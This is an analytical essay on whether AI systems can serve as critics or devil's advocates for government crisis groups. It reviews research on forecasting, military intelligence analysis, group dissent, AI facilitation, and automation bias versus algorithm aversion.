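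FutureSearch says it can infer cause from correlation in some cases, and its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* lists four conditions: one person makes the decision, the AI has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. The reasoning seems to be that if the AI already has all the decision-maker's information, the choice reveals nothing new about the situation. A president ordering a strike might meet three of these conditions, but the AI would often lack the full context, because presidents often know things from intelligence or private calls that nobody has entered into the system. FutureSearch also sells the product, and one of its intended uses, grant-making, is very different from strikes by nuclear powers.

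Researchers have found three partial solutions to the scoring problem. The cleanest is to use experiments that assign a policy at random, because the difference between the groups then measures the policy's effect, and forecasts can be scored against it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict such effects from plans that researchers had registered before they had results, using 1,459 questions from 36 papers on economic programmes. More capable models seem to predict better, though fewer of the questions are recent enough to be new to them. Vivalt thinks the forecasts can usefully inform policy. That seems right for economic policy, but governments do not impose blockades at random, so forecasts of a blockade's effects cannot be scored this way.

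Another way is to estimate what would have happened without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test on the fact-checking system of the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers used activity before each of five rule changes to project what users would have done without it, then compared that projection with what they did. They counted differences of up to 20 per cent as no change. Models and 12 people familiar with the system answered 40 questions about the results. The answers used for scoring are therefore estimates, and a different cut-off would have changed some of them. The projections also relied on records of earlier activity, which a crisis group facing its first blockade does not have.

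Alexander describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to test AI on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, which lets them see the decision's effect and how much luck contributed. An AI that failed to separate correlation from cause in Freeciv would be a poor choice for a crisis group. Success would be weaker evidence of an AI's suitability, because foreign leaders don't follow fixed rules as the game does.

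### Military analysts with an AI search tool

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested whether AI helps people understand a situation, which they must do before they can criticise a plan. The participants were German soldiers taking a master's degree in intelligence at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They had half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. Western governments blamed an air strike by the Syrian government, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of gas. About a third of the articles were unrelated to the attack, though they all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

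The researchers randomly assigned 14 soldiers to use an AI tool and 15 to use an ordinary keyword search. The AI tool answered questions in sentences with references, summarised articles, and labelled names and places. The researchers marked the soldiers' answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who did the same work without AI or a time limit and took nearly four hours on average.

Soldiers with AI scored 18.2 on average, compared with 11.5 for those without. Their probability estimates for various claims were also closer to the experts' estimates, though this difference was barely significant. They were no more confident in their judgements than the other group.

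Most of the gain came from factual questions, such as how many people the gas had injured. On questions that needed a longer argument, the researchers found no significant difference. With 29 participants, they would have missed a modest one, and several of these questions came at the end, when both groups were running out of time. The simplest explanation is that the tool helped soldiers find the right articles faster. This would be useful to a crisis group's staff, but it is a different task from finding the flaw in a plan. The marking would also not have shown any case in which the AI helped a soldier see something the experts had missed.

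Two trick questions are more relevant to using AI as a critic. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The correct answer to both was "none", but the AI search gave a wrong answer each time. Nitzl and colleagues explain that it always finds some passage that could answer the question. A similar system asked what is wrong with a plan may always find something, even when the plan is sound. The tool is old, and newer models may be better at answering "nothing". Anyone choosing an AI challenger should include a few sound plans in the trial to see whether it reports flaws in them.

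### Errors that someone can check

AI already corrects experts in some fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers first looked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. A crisis group would want a challenger to catch its mistakes in the same way. In physics this was possible because people who doubted the model could recheck the calculation.

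Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can reward a model for right answers only where they know those answers. If the gap keeps growing, each new model will be better at checking a plan's calculations but not much better at judging its politics, and officials who see it do well on the calculations may trust it on both.

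A crisis plan contains both kinds of claim. In the blockade example, officials can check the three-day gas gap but not whether a frigate captain will turn away. They could ask the AI to mark which of its objections someone could settle within the hour, and how, then deal with those first.

None of the tests so far gave a model a crisis plan with known flaws and counted how many it found. The tournaments score predictions, the Munich soldiers answered questions about an attack that had already happened, and the physics problems had definite solutions. These results make it plausible that a current model would catch a planner's arithmetic errors and forecast about as well as an expert on familiar questions, but they don't measure how often it would find fatal flaws in a crisis plan.

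Old plans can be used to test models, but accounts of them appear in the models' training data. A model that condemns the Bay of Pigs landing may be drawing on accounts of its failure rather than finding flaws in the plan. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a 2026 finding that instructing models to answer as if an outcome were unknown does not reliably make them reason that way. Invented plans avoid this problem, but their flaws will be ones that the test's designers could think of. Researchers could also use forecasters' written explanations, such as those from forecasting tournaments that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examines. Since the outcomes of those forecasts are known, researchers could ask a model to find the weak arguments and then check whether the forecasts they supported were less accurate.

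A critic also has to ask the right question. Good Judgment says that in its trials, models drafting forecasting questions assumed data that did not exist and missed the political context that made a question useful. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the fault would be serious in an AI meant to challenge plans. For example, the AI might estimate very well how many escorts the ally needs but overlook whether the island's government wants them.

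### What false alarms cost

Suppose an AI challenger reviews 100 plans, of which 20 have a fatal flaw. It warns about 70 per cent of the flawed plans and 30 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Flawed plans | Sound plans | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI warns | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| AI does not warn | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only 14 of the 38 warnings (37 per cent) are right, even though the system catches most of the flawed plans, because there are four times as many sound plans that could set off a false alarm. If leaders spend half an hour on each warning, they use 19 hours, 12 of them on plans with no serious flaw.

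Catching 14 disasters is well worth twelve hours if the group has the time, which it may not in a crisis. Assuming the errors are independent, a group weighing three sound plans would get at least one false warning about two times in three, and would have to deal with it while handling the rest of the crisis. After several false alarms, leaders may also stop reading the warnings carefully and so miss some of the 14 disasters.

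The lack of a warning from the AI is only mildly reassuring. Of the 62 plans that draw no warning, six are fatally flawed. A leader who treats the lack of a warning as approval still runs a risk of nearly 10 per cent, about half the 20 per cent risk without the AI.

The value of a warning also depends on how good the plans are. If careful staff work has left only five flawed plans in 100, about 11 per cent of the same AI's warnings are correct. If half the plans are flawed, 70 per cent are correct. An AI that did well in a trial with many flawed plans could therefore annoy a competent staff with false warnings, even if it was just as good at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

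When most plans are sound, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the warnings more than catching extra flaws does. If the AI in the example caught 90 per cent of the flawed plans, 43 per cent of its warnings would be correct. If it still caught 70 per cent but objected to only 10 per cent of the sound plans, 64 per cent would be correct. Keeping only the objections that recur over several runs might remove some false alarms, but not those the model repeats every time.

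Some older models had far worse rates. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted whether conflicts would escalate, in one condition using only what they had learned in training. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage, including Yemen and South Sudan. It therefore caught every escalation, but only 53 of its 210 warnings were right. GPT-4o caught 32 of those 53 escalations, and its warnings were right 22 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had picked cases at random. In eight countries with more coverage, GPT-4o missed every escalation. A single false-alarm rate would have hidden that it warned too often in the first group of countries and too rarely in the second.

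The example also assumes that the AI gives each plan a yes or no. A real challenger usually writes a list of objections, and almost any plan deserves a few. Officials could ask for two lists, one of objections that would each make the plan fail and one of objections that would only make it slower or more expensive, and tell the AI that the first list may be empty.

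## Experiments with assigned dissenters, human and AI

A correct objection doesn't help a crisis group that ignores it or responds by thinking up more reasons to go ahead. Psychologists and management researchers have studied for decades how groups react to an appointed critic, nearly always a person. More recently, a few teams have given the role to a large language model.

### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

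Many of the older experiments gave people a case about a company and asked them to recommend a strategy. Some groups worked by consensus, talking until they agreed. Others used devil's advocacy or a variant called dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also put forward a rival proposal. By the late 1980s, research had found that groups using either method made better strategic decisions than consensus groups, according to the summary in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989).

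To find out why, Schweiger and Sandberg compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used one of the conflict methods did significantly better than their average member. Consensus groups did not, so the researchers found no sign that discussion had improved their work.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed fast-rising middle managers over time as they used these three methods. Researchers disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry worked better, and Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the question by pooling the studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. The answer matters less for an AI challenger, because it can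 criticise a plan and propose another in the same memo.

Other experiments compared dissent with an "expert" approach, in which staff specialists prepare an analysis and a proposal for the decision-makers, roughly as options reach the National Security Council. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both conflict methods better than this approach. Schwenk's 1990 review, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe it, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received the critique in writing or on videotape rather than in person, much as officials would receive an AI's memo.

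Criticism took time and caused friction. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two conflict methods in 25 groups. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion but also had more emotional conflict. That conflict could make a decision harder to carry out, which matters for ministers who must work together on the plan they argued over.

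### Assigned and authentic dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, thinks a real critic does something that an appointed one cannot. Her example in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) is the Catholic Church, which created the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints and abolished the traditional post in 1983. When the Church considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Nemeth and her students twice tested whether real critics have a different effect from appointed ones.

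In her first experiment, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each participant chose one of eight levels of compensation, and all chose less than $150,000. They then read scripted messages presented as coming from the rest of the group. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, while in others one member argued for a high award, either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

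Participants then wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the position they already held. If officials react this way, a devil's advocate could make them more certain of a bad plan and also let them say they had heard the objections.

For the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) gave groups a management problem to discuss over eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Some groups thought she was sincere. The rest knew she had been asked to object. Of these, some knew nothing about her real opinion, some knew she agreed with the objections, and some knew she disagreed with them. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

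Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when the group knew she believed what she was arguing. In that case she held the same opinion and made the same arguments as the sincere dissenter, so the benefit disappeared only because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

In her account for general readers, Nemeth says which condition did better but not by how much. She measured thoughts and ideas, while the strategy experiments measured the quality of a plan. So her results don't prove that appointed critics are useless. They fit the older findings if an appointed critic is better than none and a sincere one is better still.

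German researchers found that real disagreement does more than a devil's advocate to reduce a group's bias towards information that supports its favourite option. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into 67 groups of three, then observed how strongly each group looked for such information. They varied whether the members all favoured the same option at the start and whether the group used a devil's advocate, with about 17 groups for each combination. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reached the same conclusion from experiments with groups of two to seven, in which a devil's advocate helped, but less than genuine dissent.

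Confidence partly explained the result. A group that finds it is split becomes less confident and looks harder at evidence against its preferred option. A unanimous group that hears a colleague argue an assigned objection has less reason to doubt itself, because it knows that everyone still agrees.

Initial unanimity is particularly dangerous when everyone is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them, a setup called a "hidden profile". Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate.

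In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and they also used a devil's advocate. An AI challenger may likewise help most where somebody already has doubts, as several of Kennedy's advisers did in 1961.

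### What kind of dissenter an AI is

A human devil's advocate gains little by pressing an unpopular case and so often lets the majority win, according to *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions. An AI should not be half-hearted in this way, because it has no career to protect and no friends in the group, and it can attack the tenth plan as thoroughly as the first.

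Using an AI as the dissenter does not obviously solve the problem that Nemeth found. She thinks people take a sincere dissenter seriously because he believes what he says and has the courage to keep saying it. An AI risks nothing by objecting, and everyone in the meeting knows it was told to object. On Nemeth's evidence, that knowledge could be enough to keep its objections from having the same effect.

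Another possible, more hopeful explanation is that sincere dissent works better because it helps officials distinguish flawed plans from sound ones. A critic who must object to every plan gives no information by objecting, but an objection from a colleague who approves most plans is worth listening to. If this explanation is right, officials could ask an AI to assess each plan instead of telling it to attack.

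However, Nemeth's second experiment counts against this explanation. Even when the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with her assigned position, and so could take her objection as a reflection of her judgement, it had no significant effect. Researchers could test the question directly by showing every group the same AI critique, telling some groups that the AI had been instructed to object and others that it had simply reviewed the plan.

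An AI might also help without persuading anybody. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees other people to speak even if the challenger is wrong. An AI that objected first might make it easier for an official with private doubts to voice them.

### An AI facilitator in 138 groups

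The best recent evidence comes from an experiment in which the AI did more than object. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues recruited 414 people online and put them into groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. They randomly assigned 46 groups to work without AI, 46 to have a private AI assistant for each member, and 46 to share one assistant in the group chat.

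The task was a hidden profile. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member saw two more that the others did not. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the others had three each, but one member's information favoured A, another's B and the third's C. Each member received a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

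The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a score from 0 to 100 to each of three ways of stepping in:

- A summary scored higher when members were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves.
- A nudge scored higher when someone had gone quiet or had made only vague comments.
- A devil's advocate message scored higher when the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives.

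Each score fell if the AI had recently done the same thing or the discussion had just begun. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that kind of message; otherwise it stayed silent. For example, three members might settle on B after a few messages without any objections, which could give scores of 85 for devil's advocacy, 50 for a summary and 20 for a nudge. The AI would then name B as the group's choice, pick a rival option and argue for it in under 75 words. If anybody posted a new message before the AI had finished, the software discarded the draft and scored the conversation again, so that the AI didn't reply to an outdated discussion.

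Groups chose the right candidate unanimously in 32.6 per cent of cases without the AI and 56.5 per cent with it. The private and shared versions did equally well, each succeeding in 26 of 46 cases. An effect this large would be valuable, but its size is uncertain. With the two versions combined, the AI multiplied the odds of success by 2.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 5.64).

Success required a unanimous vote, so an AI that merely helped people agree would also raise the score. It did help them agree. Messages of agreement rose by nearly 60 per cent in both versions, and the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times higher with the private AI and 4.75 times higher with the shared one. With 46 groups in each condition, only one set of counts fits those odds:

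| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private AI | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared AI | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Among unanimous groups, 65 per cent were right without the AI and 69 per cent with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from groups agreeing more often, and very little from their agreements being more reliable. The share of all groups that were unanimously wrong also rose, from 17 to 25 per cent.

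This is still better than blind agreement. For every 46 groups, the AI added 14 or 15 unanimous votes, and 11 of those were right. If the groups had picked one member's favourite at random, they would have been right a third of the time. But a crisis group doesn't need unanimity the way these groups did. A president can decide while his advisers are split, and the split is a sign that the case is doubtful. An AI that turned most splits into agreement could remove that sign.

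It is also unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed. Nearly everyone with an AI saw a summary, but only 56 per cent of participants with the private version and 76 per cent with the shared one saw a devil's advocate message. The AI was told to list in the summary how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. The right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, so this count pointed towards the answer. I suspect that the count helped more than the objections did, though only an experiment that tested the three kinds of message separately could show this. A choice between escorts and a blockade inspection scheme can't be settled by a count of this kind.

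Córdova and colleagues did not tell the AI any of the candidates' ratings, and they see this as promising for groups that can't share secrets with a machine. The shared version's instructions did list which member held facts about which attributes, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A crisis group could approximate this by telling an AI which department follows which subject, but nobody can list the facts that an official has not thought to mention.

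Groups with the shared AI did mention more of the facts about candidate A that only one member knew, averaging 2.3 of the six, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. Groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without an AI. People also liked the shared version more, and some of those with private assistants disliked knowing that their colleagues were reading different messages. Officials would probably mind this more, since each might wonder what messages the others were getting.

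The AI caused no detectable friction. Participants rated mutual respect and the flow of discussion about the same in all conditions, whereas a human devil's advocate has sometimes left teams angrier. One reason may be that the AI never said it was playing devil's advocate, because it was instructed not to label its messages. It also mixed its objections with summaries and polite reminders, which may have made it seem less like an appointed opponent.

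The study did not compare the AI with a human facilitator. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which AI facilitation led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. Alsobay and colleagues detected no difference in performance between the AI and ordinary participants given the facilitator's role. A trained chief of staff who asks quiet people what they know might do as well as the AI or better.

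The task was also easier than a crisis can be, because the three members of each group began with different preferences and one began with information that favoured the right answer. The hardest case for a challenger is a group that already agrees on the wrong plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that unaided groups almost always fail in that case, and Córdova and colleagues suggest testing it next.

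### Seniors, juniors and an AI critic

Two members of Córdova's team, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, had already worked with two colleagues on a 2024 study of an AI devil's advocate for groups. That study is now mainly of historical interest, because later designers tried to fix what they saw as the system's weaknesses. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites Chiang's work as evidence that groups can rely too much on AI contributions. The same South Korean laboratory also cites the 2024 system when it criticizes AI devil's advocates for speaking at the wrong moment and raising objections too general to change anyone's mind.

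Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied rank, which Córdova's groups of equals did not have. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, they divided 48 people into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group spent 20 minutes discussing whom to promote and another 20 discussing which contractor to hire. Background notes led the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a quarter of the pay, a few dollars, but everyone was paid in full.

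Each group did one task alone and one with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. GPT-4o first acknowledged the majority's view and then gently questioned it. Juniors and seniors both became more satisfied, and juniors' rating of the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. But juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, and one senior admitted to increasingly ignoring the AI as the discussion went on.

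In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a way for the junior to object in secret. The junior could send a private message to the AI, which would rephrase it and post it as its own opinion. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that the seniors could not tell which objections came from a person. The researchers expected this to protect juniors.

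It made them feel worse. The table shows juniors' average ratings out of seven. There were 24 juniors in the groups without AI and 12 in each of the other conditions.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe to speak up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

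The middle column's figure for feeling safe and the spread of the answers are both identical to those in the 2025 result, so the larger experiment probably includes the same 12 groups. The column therefore should not count as a second confirmation of that result.

Juniors with the relay also reported more time pressure and mental effort than juniors without AI. They had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. They also typed more, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the AI only posted its own counterarguments, workload did not increase significantly.

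The seniors' reaction explains much of the disappointment. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the seniors dismissed a junior's argument, she knew it was hers but could not defend it without revealing herself. When they ignored the AI's own objections, no junior lost face.

The relay would probably do more damage in a crisis group, where an objection's weight depends on who makes it. If the CIA director doubts that an uprising will follow a landing, the others should know that the doubt comes from the person who has read the reports from inside the country. An AI that rephrased the doubt as its own idea would hide its source. The content might also reveal who raised the objection, since only one or two people in the group may know the secret it relies on.

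An AI that raises its own objections seems safer. Some juniors said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, which fits Nemeth's point about breaking a majority's unanimity. But about 80 per cent of the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiments can't show whether the AI improved any decision. They suggest that it can make people happier with a process in which the seniors still get their way. That could be harmful in government if a junior official who would otherwise have resigned or gone to the president decides that the meeting was fair.

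Lee and colleagues propose requiring each member to post a short reply to the AI's objection before the group votes. This would take a few minutes and make the objection harder to ignore. The AI could also help a doubtful official build her own case, which she would present under her own name. One junior said that she would use the AI to support her opinions but not to replace her voice. The group would then hear better arguments from a sincere dissenter, but none of these studies tested this arrangement.

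### From online volunteers to ministers and generals

Senior people also have the habits that a challenger is supposed to correct. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues, in *Biased information search in group decision making*, found that groups preferred information supporting their favourite option, and that this bias was stronger the more their members had agreed beforehand. A second experiment found the same bias in managers. For the most senior groups, the evidence is historical. Klocke (2007) cites an analysis of past decisions in which top management teams that were more open to outside information decided better. Hindsight can distort such studies, as it can distort the groupthink cases.

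Ministers therefore probably also search for supporting evidence and fail to share useful facts. It is much less certain that an AI would help them as much as it helped Córdova's volunteers. Those groups were strangers who typed to one another for a median of 7.7 minutes, in messages averaging eight words. Members of a crisis group talk for hours over several days, have worked together for years, and will want one another's support in future. Their staff have already collected many of the facts, so there may be less for an AI to draw out. But they also have far more to keep track of, so a good summary might be more useful to them than to three people comparing ten ratings.

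Córdova and colleagues cite a study of professionals that gives reason for caution. People from one company developed product ideas, and individuals with an AI did about as well as teams without one, but adding the AI to a team made no significant difference. Developing products differs from choosing a military response, but the participants were at least experienced colleagues doing familiar work. If that pattern holds in government, an AI challenger would help a staff officer drafting an option alone more than the council that later considers it.

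Rank is likely to matter more in government than in the laboratory. In the 2025 experiment, a job title and a few dollars were enough to create a wide gap in how safe people felt speaking up, even before the AI joined. Juniors rated their safety at 3.67 out of seven, and seniors at 5.94. A colonel who contradicts a general risks a career. If a gentle AI critic could not make juniors feel safer when so little was at stake, it is unlikely to do so by itself in a cabinet room.

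A leader can change that in ways the "seniors" in an experiment had no reason to try. A president who reads out the AI's best objection and asks each adviser to answer it gives the objection his own authority. He could also ask who else shares it, which Kennedy failed to do before the Bay of Pigs. But if he joked about the AI's first mistake, few people would want to be seen agreeing with the AI.

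## Experiments on how people respond to AI advice

Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion when they reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. Automation bias could lead a leader to drop a sound plan because of the AI's criticism, while algorithm aversion could lead a leader to go ahead with a bad plan because the warning came from software.

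Governments have worried more about automation bias than about aversion, but aversion can also lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

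Automation bias can also mean doing nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when leaders treat the lack of a warning as approval.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had been to university. The civilians came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and made its recommendation right or wrong at random.

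To count errors, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Civilians were therefore more prone to automation bias than cadets. The percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all these rounds, including those where the AI was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

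Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But the row probably includes many people who had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of AI advice per round, about 524 rounds should have included advice, close to the 516 in the table. The table therefore seems to include rounds where the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched, so a cadet whose first answer was right and matched the advice would count as averse.

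Other figures do suggest that people were reluctant to change their minds. Over all ten rounds, cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations and civilians after 23 per cent. Because the recommendations were right or wrong at random, about half of them probably contradicted the person's first answer. So when contradicted, cadets changed their answer at most about 28 per cent of the time, and civilians at most about 46 per cent. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst, so this looks more like reluctance to take advice than distrust of machines.

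The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

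Horowitz and Kahn's original analysis of the nine-country survey, published in 2024, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little more were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may therefore be at the stage where this risk is highest. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

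A system's good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crisis group may therefore be most likely to accept a bad objection after the AI has made several good ones.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), tested decisions about lethal strikes. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, mainly harm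 to civilians.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study. The finding is also narrow. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project tested whether personnel would defer more to AI intelligence than to human intelligence. They deferred less to the AI, but they may still have approved too many strikes based on both sources. Testing for automation bias in the stricter sense requires advice that is known to be wrong, as in the West Point experiment.

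The gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this information as three pieces of source data for each strike, added in the second experiment. According to the abstract reproduced there, explanations also led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

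Explanations are useful to a crisis group only if they help it tell good advice from bad. An explanation that makes people trust all of the AI's advice more would reduce their aversion to it but increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, and that the best designs get people to verify the output themselves. In the blockade example, an AI that doubts whether merchant crews will sail should give the shipping companies' phone numbers and the question to ask, rather than a long explanation of sailors' psychology, which would be more impressive but harder to check.

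Accounts of the war in Gaza describe soldiers behaving very differently from those in the experiments. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts an Israeli officer's testimony that he took about 20 seconds to check a target proposed by an AI system and added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes the investigation behind this account and says analysts had to examine each suggestion independently. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. If the testimony is accurate, workload and orders may explain the difference, because participants in an experiment have no queue of targets and no commander waiting for the next one.

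Distrust of AI would also have a different effect in a crisis group. It made the Israeli participants more cautious, because an officer who rejects an AI's proposed target holds fire. But a minister who rejects an AI's objection to a strike goes ahead with it, so the same distrust could make a crisis group more reckless.

### An adviser people liked but did not follow

Aircraft identification and strike approval both involve one-way advice, but officials would probably argue with an AI that challenged their plans. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice given in live conversation. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and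 some had no discussion. Everyone who had an adviser was told truthfully whether it was an AI or a person.

Participants rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, differences that could easily be due to chance. With about 150 people in each group, the researchers could have missed an effect of a few pounds. The amount people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they finally chose.

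A government trying out an AI challenger should therefore be wary of satisfaction surveys. If officials behaved like these participants, they would praise the AI and keep their existing plan. Recording each official's preferred option before and after they read the critique would be more informative.

### Persuasion by volume

AI can change people's minds when instructed to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

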